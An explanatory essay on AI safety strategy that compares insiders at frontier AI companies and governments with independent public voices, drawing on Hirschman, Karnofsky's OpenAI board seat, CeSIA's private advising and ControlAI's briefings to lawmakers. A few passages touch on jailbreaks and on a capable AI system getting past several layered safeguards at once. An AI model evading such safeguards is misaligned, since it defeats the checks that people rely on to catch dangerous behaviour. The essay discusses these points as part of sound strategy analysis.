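# Insider Influence and the Independent Public Voice in AI Safety Strategy

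## The choice and the terms it is stated in

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some people in the field think the harm could include human extinction, and they disagree about where someone who believes this should work. Some join the companies that build the most capable systems, or the governments that might regulate those companies, and try to change decisions from within. Others stay outside these institutions and argue publicly to journalists, voters and legislators.

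Suppose a machine-learning researcher who believes AI could cause a catastrophe has two job offers. One is from the safety team of a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). The other is from an independent non-profit that studies the same models from outside.

The company mainly offers her access to its internal information and to the people who make its decisions. She might work with a model months before the public hears of it, and read results that the company never publishes. The company also has the computing equipment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how safety research left the universities, reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. No charity has that much to spend on an experiment. In *Bengio: 'If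 you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asks safety-minded staff to quit but acknowledges that staff have vastly more information and resources than the public. She should still ask what her particular team would let her see, because some company employees told Transformer that they have little more access to models than academics do.

In exchange she gives up some control over what she can say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before release, and that their comments were mostly about how the work would look. The employee said the prospect of review also influenced which projects people were willing to start, an effect that readers of the published papers could not detect. She would probably also hold shares in the company, which would give her a conflict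 of interest, meaning a financial, career or social stake that could bias what she says or concludes. That matters for her public credibility, which here means how much people without inside knowledge change their beliefs because she says something.

The non-profit would leave her much freer to choose her subject, publish what she finds and criticise whom she likes. But she would see only what the companies release or agree to show her, and she would have to work on a smaller budget. Nor would she be independent of everybody. Much of the money for this work comes from a small circle of donors, the largest of which, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports the figure.)

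Joe Benton made a choice of this kind in late summer 2026, when he left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent evaluator. Companies give such organisations access to their models or data so that they can assess the risks. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the political will to restrain AI development will not appear until people outside the companies can see the frontier. He gave up his own access to it in the hope of helping them see it. He does not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith, and writes that many of them feel caught between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their places, and continuing, which may make them part of enormous harm.

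### Insiders and independent public voices

From here on, an insider is a safety-minded person who works for a company or government that makes decisions about AI, or who advises one privately and has its trust. The person's job title does not matter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was as much an insider as anyone on the safety team. He had spent three years on pretraining (the expensive first stage of building a model), according to the resignation note that Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

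An independent public voice is a person with no job or financial stake in such an institution who argues openly to the press, the public and lawmakers. Many researchers at non-profits and universities belong to neither category, because they are independent but publish only technical papers and leave it to others to tell the public or lawmakers what ought to happen. The researcher with two offers would therefore not become an independent public voice just by taking the non-profit job. She would be in a position to become one, but her new employer might prefer that she didn't, particularly if its work depends on the goodwill of the companies it studies.

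### Four distinctions

People who talk about "insiders" and "outsiders" in AI safety often have several contrasts in mind at once. The terms may distinguish people by whether they are on the payroll, whether they speak in private or in public, or whether their demands are moderate or radical. Sometimes they also separate people who try to change what companies do from those who try to change what governments do.

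People who advise privately tend to ask for less than people who campaign in public. An employee who wants her managers to keep asking for her opinion has a reason to give it quietly and to request things they could grant this quarter. A campaigner without access to decision-makers needs attention first, and a large demand attracts more of it than a small one. Private advisers also tend to stay inside the Overton window, the range of policies a person can propose at a given time without seeming extreme, because a minister or an executive can do little with advice outside it.

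These are only tendencies, and counterexamples are easy to find. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who managed Benton there, says publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Someone can hold such a frightening view of the risk, however, and still ask for very modest measures. Independent people also differ widely in what they ask for. Benton wants companies to disclose more about the pace of their progress, report safety incidents, meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks and submit to outside assessment. He adds that merely holding progress at its present speed could be a win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, hopes for agreements between governments that would halt frontier development "for a very long time" (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). Both speak publicly from outside the companies, but a legislator who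 would readily vote for Benton's measures might refuse even to discuss MIRI's.

Keeping the contrasts separate matters because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If moderate proposals pass more often than radical ones, that is a reason to make moderate proposals, but not to take a job at a frontier company, since outsiders can make moderate proposals too. Likewise, a story about a civil servant who was persuaded by a good memo shows little about how a chief executive with investors and rivals would treat the same memo.

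Some cases are harder to place, and they help show what the definitions imply. The first is a campaigner who briefs a lawmaker in private. ControlAI, a campaign group that also works through the press, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers about the risks of advanced AI. These meetings look like insider work because they are private and aimed at the state. But if the campaigner makes the same case in the meeting as in the newspapers, and has no job or money at stake with the institution, she is still an independent public voice. If the lawmaker begins to rely on her and calls her about the wording of amendments, and she starts to hold back criticism so that the calls continue, she has become a trusted private adviser. That makes her an insider even though nobody has paid her, and it would be difficult to say exactly when she became one.

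A speaker can be independent of one institution but not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone is independent without saying of whom. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, test frontier models and publish many of their findings. They work for a government that makes AI policy, so by the definition they are insiders. But they have no stake in the companies whose models they test, and a reader has much less reason to discount their report on a model than the company's own. The same reader should be as wary of their judgment of the British government's AI policy as of any other employee's judgment of an employer.

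A professor who keeps her university post and consults for a frontier company a few days a year is not on its staff, and she may give interviews every week. But she has a financial stake, so she is not strictly an independent public voice, at least on matters that touch that company. Whether she is an insider depends on whether anybody there listens to her, which outsiders can rarely check. If the company wants her name on a list of advisers but ignores her memos, she has given up her independence without gaining influence.

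The definition of an independent public voice mentions only jobs and money, so it leaves out personal ties. Safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends, partners and former colleagues inside the frontier companies, as Transformer describes. Someone with no shares in a company and no salary from it may still find it painful to say in public that their friends there are endangering the world. Such ties count as conflicts of interest in the sense given above. They do not disqualify the speaker, but they are a reason to treat independence as a matter of degree.

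### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual starting point for thinking about dissent in organisations is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). It describes how members of a failing organisation respond, whether they are customers of a firm, citizens of a state or parents at a school. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can complain and try to repair things, which he called voice. An organisation can tell from exit that something is wrong, but it needs voice to learn what. The two can also work against each other. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, and the school loses the people best able to say what had gone wrong. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, and Hirschman expected loyal members to speak up. Later writers on employment are less sure that they will, because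 managers may treat a complaint as disloyalty, and a loyal employee who knows this may keep quiet.

Parts of Hirschman's scheme apply to AI companies almost unchanged. Safety researchers resemble the attentive parents, and when they leave, a company loses its best-informed critics. But the scheme does not distinguish between the two offers described at the start of this section. Hirschman used "voice" for both petitions to management and protest meant to rouse public opinion, so a safety researcher who argues with her chief executive and a campaigner who argues with him on television are both exercising voice. The campaigner may never have belonged to the company, in which case she cannot exit it.

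The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell found a related gap when he applied Hirschman's ideas to Argentina under its most repressive government. In *On the Fruitful Convergences of Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he proposed the term "horizontal voice" for what people say to one another, as opposed to what they say to those in power, and argued that the other kinds of voice depend on it. Employees who compare their worries over lunch are using horizontal voice, and those conversations may well determine whether any of them later raises the matter with a manager. The choice between insider and public work also requires a distinction by audience. Private advice reaches only the person who can act on it, who can ignore it without anyone knowing, while public argument reaches third parties who cannot act directly but may be able to penalize that person for ignoring it.

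Exit and voice can also be combined. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country helped prompt those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets, and Hirschman later revised his account to allow for this. A researcher who resigns from an AI company and publishes her reasons is also using both.

### How the field came to be split

In its first decade the field had almost no insiders, because there were almost no relevant institutions for them to work in. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the dangers of very capable AI at Oxford by 2003. The computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. For most of this period, academics who knew of the subject tended to regard it as fringe.

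From the early 2010s, people with these concerns began to find jobs at DeepMind in London, and later at OpenAI, which could give them more money and research time than a university. At first they gave up little in return. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which presented safety as its reason for existing, so worried researchers could now join a frontier company that said it shared their worries. Around 2022, as the race to sell products sped up, DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish.

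Non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR let people do technical work outside the companies. Governments became employers too in 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Some people have worked in all three settings. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and later led safety work at the American government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

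MIRI moved the other way, towards the public. After spending most of its existence on technical research, it announced in 2024 that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It said it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. In a post that May on its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) ranked policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In September 2026, within about two weeks of Benton's departure, Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the whole industry, and key staff still at the company endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our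 lives'*.

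## How private advice changes decisions

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2024. Within days, the institute asked him to help word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies were about to make at an international summit in South Korea. He had to get the technical details right, he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote about two years later as he prepared to leave.

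An expert outside government could have spotted the same errors, but she would probably have read the text only after the companies had agreed to it, when changing a sentence would have meant going back to all of them. Irving saw the draft while it was still easy to correct. Private advisers often owe their influence to such timing, and they need not be wiser or more persuasive than outside critics.

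### Seeing, attending and drafting

Advisers to a company benefit mostly from access to unpublished results and plans, while advisers to a government often benefit more from knowing how a decision is being made. A government adviser can find out which official is writing the text, when it is due and what another ministry disliked about the last version. Even a good argument is unlikely to change anything if it reaches the wrong official or arrives after the deadline.

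People have different degrees of access to decisions. *Let's have more partial insiders*, an essay about people who have some of an employee's access without the job, distinguishes between the power to make a decision, the power to veto it, the chance to argue about it, and the chance to write a memo that somebody might read. Most advisers have only the last two. Even these can matter a good deal when the decision is about who else takes part. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office at first planned to draft its code of practice for AI companies with industry alone. Somebody got the plan changed, and civil society groups took part too.

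Charbel-Raphael co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and spends much of his time on European policy. His essay lists fourteen such achievements, including the Seoul commitments. He phrases them as questions ("who convinced Rishi Sunak on AI risks?") because he often doesn't know the answer.

He is more definite about two texts that CeSIA helped to write. The first is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started and the OECD runs. It is a list of questions for AI companies, whose answers become public. CeSIA made sure it included questions on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become unreasonable unless the company reduced them. The second is a UNESCO report on "red lines", meaning things that nobody should do with AI or that AI systems should never do. The draft covered how people use AI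 but not how the systems themselves behave, so it largely missed the danger of humans losing control of them. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, and UNESCO's working group added it.

Offering finished text works better than offering an opinion, partly because busy officials who agree that a report has a gap would otherwise have to find time to fill it. Text that one institution has adopted also makes the next request easier. Charbel-Raphael often tells officials that they can support a measure "without political risk" because another official document already uses the same framing. A sentence that CeSIA gets into a UNESCO report this year could therefore help it persuade a French ministry next year.

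These gains are small, however. A question about whistleblowers puts some pressure on a company to describe its policy in public, but the company can answer vaguely and change nothing. The UNESCO section will matter only if a government later acts on it.

### Earning trust before raising the large risks

When Charbel-Raphael moved from technical work into policy, he was what he now calls a bazooka. He means someone who delivers prepared talking points at a meeting, whatever the official had hoped to discuss, because there may never be a second meeting. He thinks many technically trained newcomers behave this way because they believe there is very little time left.

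He now prefers to start as a "useful assistant" who listens, finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or introducing someone the official ought to know. The topic may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the assistant's real concern. By then the assistant has become a trusted adviser, who can raise the largest risks and expect the official to listen. He adds that the adviser does have to raise them eventually, or risks becoming a sycophant.

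Sometimes an adviser can get an alarming message across without delivering it herself. People who can bring senior officials together often don't feel free to speak bluntly, but they can invite someone who does. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, has had policymakers attend a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who regards catastrophe as almost certain. Charbel-Raphael reports that some of them left shaken. The organisers could presumably keep talking to them afterwards and still seem reasonable, since they hadn't delivered the message themselves.

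A bad first meeting does more harm when fewer other people could make the same decision. A campaigner who annoys one member of a parliament has hundreds more to try. Charbel-Raphael estimates that perhaps three or four people in the executive branch matter for AI, and that they all know one another. He sees this as a reason to be patient, but also to concentrate on those few people, since he would rather brief two or three officials well than try to convert a parliament.

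His argument depends heavily on how France is governed. The European Union has already passed the main law on AI, which leaves French legislators less to decide. The President's office sets the country's long-term direction, while the Prime Minister's office and a few ministries decide, for example, what the French AI safety institute does and what France puts on the agenda when it chairs the G7. International bodies have no parliament to lobby, or none with much power over AI, and even a law needs officials willing to enforce it.

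Britain is different, because the Prime Minister comes from the legislature and rebellious members can force the government to act, so ControlAI briefs many lawmakers there. Charbel-Raphael leans against copying its approach in France but isn't completely sure. With three times the staff, he would happily assign a third of them to it. He has no experience of the United States, but he thinks one state legislator, Scott Wiener, made a great difference to California's frontier AI law. Someone deciding whom to brief should therefore start with where her own country makes its decisions, and may well reach a different answer from his.

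Irving's experience in Britain fits the idea that trust grows from narrow work. At first he spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% went to broad questions across most of the institute's research teams. *Reflections on AISI* describes a similar pattern for the institute as a whole, which tended to get more freedom when it used its unusual freedom within government to produce results.

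Irving also benefited from a shortage of experts. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that all kinds of safety work lacked people, but that technical work close to policy lacked them most, especially senior researchers. A government with few experts has more reason to listen to each of them than a company with hundreds does. All but one of the people he consulted about the move thought the institute was the better choice.

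Both men are describing a method that worked for them. Nobody has counted the assistants who sent helpful notes for a year and were never consulted, so it is hard to say how reliable the method is. It is also slow, which matters a lot to anyone who thinks the important decisions will come within a year or two.

### Inside a frontier company

A safety researcher at a company can sometimes act on her own advice. If she thinks the system that monitors a model for dangerous behaviour is weak, she may be able to build a better one and get it installed, whereas an outsider could only describe the weakness and hope the company fixes it.

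In 2026, one writer on the role of outsiders guessed that insiders are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risks from their own company's models, if the company already takes those risks seriously. Insiders have more data and computing power, know which safety techniques the company uses, and have permission to change them.

These figures are not based on measurements, and the two ends of the range would support quite different career advice. If the true figure is 3, an outsider who invents a technique that four companies adopt, with equal benefit to each, has done more than an insider whose improvement stays within one company. If the true figure is 100, the outsider could not match the insider even if every frontier company adopted her technique, because there are far fewer than 100 of them.

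The same writer also considered a hypothetical, less responsible company that would not take reasonable precautions on its own but employed 10 to 30 safety-minded people who could direct about 3% of its computing power. At a frontier company, that share could be more than most charities can afford. These employees would be so busy installing known safety techniques that they would have little time to invent new ones, and outsiders could do that for them. Even so, the writer thought that most outsiders who wanted to reduce the company's risks should probably try to join that group.

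Irving once held a similar view. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the technical work he cared about would fit better in a company, and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". Companies are the easiest place for research that needs very large training runs or full access to the newest models' inner workings. But he found that their safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that people who work there can easily mistake that set for everything important. If he is right, a large productivity advantage might apply only to the approaches companies already favour, and be worth much less if those approaches fail.

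Holden Karnofsky has made a broader case about what a safety-minded company can do for the rest of the industry. He co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and discussed the move that July in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He has a conflict of interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. He volunteered this and said it was part of the reason he took the job, because much of a non-profit's value is its neutrality and nobody would have thought him neutral wherever he worked.

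Karnofsky thinks a company at the frontier can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its competitors to copy. He points to Anthropic's classifiers, programs that make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. A reputation for responsibility can also help the company recruit, which gives its rivals a reason to improve their own reputations. And the company can publicly report how a powerful model behaves in tests and in ordinary use, even if other companies don't. He thinks all this is much easier with one of the best or most popular models, so the company has to stay competitive. He says he was unsure a few years earlier whether any company could do that and still put safety first. He thinks Anthropic is managing it, but that this might not last.

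Karnofsky models the first of these routes on campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded, which asked grocers and fast-food chains to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Companies often agreed after a small protest, because the change was cheap and the publicity was bad, and perhaps half or more have kept their promises. Karnofsky thinks this was probably the funder's most successful programme ever. He thinks there are many similar measures in AI that would make the world a lot safer without making a company fall behind its competitors, and that people need to work out what they are.

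The comparison supports designing cheap measures more than it supports relying on private persuasion, because campaigners outside the food companies obtained the pledges. Karnofsky does not think voluntary measures would be enough in any case. He told Wiblin he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy.

He also denies that a company that stays in the race is making everyone else race. He argues that too many of the others do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies.

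Someone who accepts all of this still needs a further reason to take a job, because Karnofsky's case is about what a company can do, and she would be one employee. She makes a difference only if the company acts differently than it would have with someone else in her post.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Few outside advisers ever get a vote, but Karnofsky got one at OpenAI eight years before he joined Anthropic. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

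Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the partnership with OpenAI, above all the chance to influence its approach to safety, as the main reason for the grant. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to encourage alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The funder was willing to spend a lot on a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

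The same page discloses close existing ties between the two organisations. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy expected existing relationships between the staffs to help them talk productively. They may well have, but they must also have made it harder for the funder to judge impartially whether the partnership was working. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it was published.

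Critics thought Open Philanthropy gave up more than its $30 million grant for the seat on OpenAI's board. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a 2017 blog post, suggested that OpenAI benefited mainly from the public support of a funder known for its concern about AI risk, rather than from the money. By its count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The seat still comes up in arguments about strategy. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) cites it as evidence that the field's largest funder has long preferred working with AI companies to pressuring them from outside.

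Open Philanthropy said at the start that it would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but there is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. Someone who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky later wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is generally hard to establish what difference a director makes. Another person recalled hearing that the seat had led to good changes that couldn't be described because of a confidentiality agreement. Both accounts could be true, but outsiders can't check either.

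The harm is just as hard to measure. The person who had read the correspondence was sure that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and thought it would probably just have raised its next funding round sooner. Others replied that $30 million on good terms might have helped OpenAI move faster.

A single director can also lose a vote. When OpenAI announced changes to its board early in 2018, it listed four directors, so Karnofsky had one vote in four. He left the board in 2021. Even a majority's decision can be reversed. By 2023 OpenAI had a commercial arm backed by billions of dollars from Microsoft, but the non-profit's board still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. In November of that year, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them but giving few details. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave for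 Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

This shows that the formal right to make a decision can give less power than it appears to, though it is little evidence of whether Karnofsky's weekly visits had done any good. The directors could vote to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal would last only if the staff kept working and the main investor kept paying, and the directors had persuaded neither. A trusted adviser is in almost the opposite position, because she has no vote and her influence depends entirely on whether people want to listen to her.

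### Credit, correction and lost access

Charbel-Raphael estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible and consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He guesses the share may be about 90% for policy work inside government administrations. Confidentiality helps build trust, but it makes it very hard for outsiders to tell how much the work achieves.

When Charbel-Raphael published the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who also works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes it seemed to claim. He replied that he had deliberately written the list as open questions. But he agreed that listing many major outcomes and then saying CeSIA had been in some of the rooms exaggerated its role, and he edited the essay to say it had not been in the vast majority of them. The public can check, or soon will be able to check, the results he does credit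 to CeSIA, such as the Hiroshima questions and the UNESCO section.

A reader can confirm that a paragraph is in a UNESCO document, but not whether somebody else would have added it if CeSIA had not been involved. A colleague of Charbel-Raphael's suggested that outside pressure might have created the openings that insiders then used, and Charbel-Raphael partly agreed. Funders have to decide without good answers to these questions. He worries that they neglect private work because they can't see it. They could also overvalue it, since it is easy to claim credit for a meeting that left no public record.

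The commenter was more concerned about quality. If a researcher publishes a bad argument, other people criticise it and her reputation suffers, so she has a reason to do better. If an adviser sends an official a bad private memo, the official may just stop replying, and the adviser may never learn why. Where only three or four officials matter, the memo may also make them less willing to hear from anyone else who is worried about AI, and those people won't know what happened either. The commenter also feared that trusted advisers would slow things down by avoiding anything new or unwelcome.

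Charbel-Raphael replied that most of his essay was about how to avoid clumsy interventions, and that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience. That should reduce mistakes, but the remaining ones would still lack criticism. The commenter wanted insiders to tell officials plainly what they believe and why, so that trust would depend on being right. An official who knows the reasoning behind a recommendation can at least ask another expert whether it is sound.

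Private influence can also end suddenly. Charbel-Raphael acknowledges that access to the executive depends on who is in office and will most likely disappear if those officials lose an election. An organisation that has concentrated on three officials may then have to start again. Legislatures and public opinion move more slowly, but their effects are harder for a single hostile government to undo. Companies can also change quickly, as OpenAI did in 2023 when most of its directors left the board.

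Sometimes an adviser has good contacts in one country when progress depends on another. Charbel-Raphael writes that the United States has been the main obstacle in several international forums, and that if it refuses to cooperate through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. One reader suggested that this called for a more flexible strategy. He sensibly answers that anyone who can get access to the White House should make it a priority, though few people can.

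Because private advisers tend to stay inside the Overton window, their successes can be hard to interpret. One of CeSIA's main measures of success is how often official documents that will change policy cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable, so a high count may mean that CeSIA has adapted to the world more than changed it. Charbel-Raphael takes the criticism seriously, but he thinks campaigners who hold out for a moratorium sometimes neglect modest measures, such as compulsory incident reporting, that have a real chance of passing and would be better than nothing.

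How much private advice improves safety depends on how well modest measures work together. Many insiders hope to combine imperfect safeguards, such as tests, audits and reporting rules, so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But if a capable AI system could use the same ability to get past all of them, the combined failure rate might stay close to one in ten, and the second and third safeguards would add little.

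Charbel-Raphael suspects that this disagreement explains part of the divide between people who give private advice and people who campaign for something drastic. He thinks that audits, limits on deployment and liability rules fail for different enough reasons to be worth combining, but he is less sure that this is true of technical safeguards. His best argument for adding another layer is that it might catch an AI system doing something dangerous, and that this evidence could make governments willing to consider measures they would reject today.

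## What an independent public voice can do

Private advice can influence only people who agree to a meeting. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphael estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. His organization, CeSIA, also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human abilities) in 15 and "takeover" in one. He tells readers to discount his views because CeSIA's work is to hold these conversations with policymakers, but anyone with the submissions can repeat the search.

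A public speaker can do some good by telling people about a danger they have not heard of. But a politician who is privately worried may still stay silent because she expects her colleagues to think her a crank. If several of them sign the same statement, she learns that she would not be alone in speaking up. Each signature makes the next one less risky, and a proposal that sounded extreme can move inside the Overton window even if nobody has found a better argument for it.

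Public argument can also make bad conduct expensive. In the United States, more than 800 community groups are fighting plans for data centres. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. These groups mostly care about water, noise and electricity bills, so this is evidence that public anger can delay the industry's projects, but not that anyone could direct the anger at reckless training.

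Governments face a similar risk with voters. Lobbyists have the most influence on technical questions that voters ignore. Once voters care, a minister who quietly drops a safeguard may lose the party more in votes than it gains in donations. The same post gives Britain's Online Safety Act as an example. Half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament refused and ministers have since strengthened it, which the post attributes to cross-party support for protecting children.

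Outsiders can also challenge what a company says about itself. If a company publishes an argument that its new model is safe, an independent researcher can publicly point out a flaw in it, and readers will notice if the company has no answer.

### Knowledge and incentives

The writer who guessed that insiders are far more productive at making their own company's models safer thinks outsiders also have an advantage when the aim is to change how the company behaves. The writer thinks insiders are better placed to correct leaders who misunderstand a risk, and outsiders are better placed to change the incentives when acting well would lose the company money or its lead.

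Changing a company's incentives usually means fighting it, and an employee is in a poor position to do that. The company pays her salary, may have some control over her shares, and has probably had her sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone outside can complain to a regulator, support a lawsuit or point out a broken promise without these risks. The writer allows for exceptions, such as an employee so admired by her colleagues that the company would make concessions to keep her.

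In practice the two aims overlap. For years, outside researchers have published "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Each one taught the company something about its model and also embarrassed the company in front of customers and officials. The writer suggests this embarrassment may be why companies made the problem a priority. If so, breaking the models from outside may have done about as much good as working on defences inside the companies.

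Officials who understand a risk still need a reason to act on it, so outsiders may have to change a government's incentives before the government will change a company's incentives. Criticism also loses its force if nobody can follow it, and the writer expects arguments about whether a model is safe to become harder for officials and the public to understand.

### Have policymakers rejected the case or never heard it?

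Gabriel Alfour designed ControlAI's campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard the case against building superintelligence, so they have not rejected it.

Alfour divides campaigning into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. ControlAI buys advertisements to reach the public and sends cold emails to politicians, then briefs them in person. He says ControlAI more or less skips persuasion, which he considers the easiest step, because politicians already care about staying alive. The hard parts are getting the meeting, explaining the problem and finding something useful a single politician can do about it.

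If he is right, the field overvalues respectability. An organisation has good reason to guard its reputation and lead with milder concerns if it thinks officials have heard the argument and dismissed it, but if they have never heard it, a polite meeting that leaves out extinction wastes the chance to tell them. Alfour says experts warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding rules, and that some advised it to campaign on "current issues". García Martínez (2026), in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, describes similar warnings from inside Parliament. The first staffers and MPs to see ControlAI's draft statement all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers have since done so.

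Alfour also argues on moral grounds that people who work on AI policy and believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear, even if staying quiet would be good tactics. His "spectre" is the field's tendency, which nobody directs, to keep finding respectable alternatives to speaking openly, such as testing models or writing policy papers that never mention extinction.

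One commenter replied that politicians can take fake actions, such as signing a vague statement, or real ones, such as passing a law that stops people from making a lot of money. Information may be enough to get a signature, but a politician would need to accept the underlying worldview before voting for the law. Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of public acts, each harder and more important than the last, and asked what "real" meant beyond "hasn't been done yet".

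Charbel-Raphael agrees that most officials are uninformed, but he doesn't think they are easy to persuade. He cites research by Broockman and Kalla on doorstep canvassing, in which ten-minute conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will change almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message several times from people who don't work together. The comparison may understate the effect of a meeting, since voters often have a settled view of the issue, unlike a lawmaker who has never thought about superintelligence. But it is a good reason to expect that some of ControlAI's signatories have forgotten the briefing by now.

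### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024, with about three staff on the project and no contacts in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, reports that by 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the elected Commons and the unelected Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI also works in other countries, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by its chief executive, Miotti (2026), puts the total by March at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

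The British statement is milder than the campaign behind it. Lawmakers who sign it note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority, but they do not have to give that warning themselves or call for a ban. They also say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

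Some lawmakers have done more than sign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel also introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drawn up, to prevent the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a lawmaker who is not a minister, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills very rarely become law.

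ControlAI's staff asked for the signatures and helped to write the amendment and the bill, so it seems fair to give them credit for all three. It is harder to judge how much these are worth. lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. The most similar, a climate campaign called Zero Hour, signed up 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI signed up about 94 a year, on a subject that few of them had heard of. But Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion and won a climate law within three and a half years. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They also chose the comparisons, and the eight campaigns asked for very different things.

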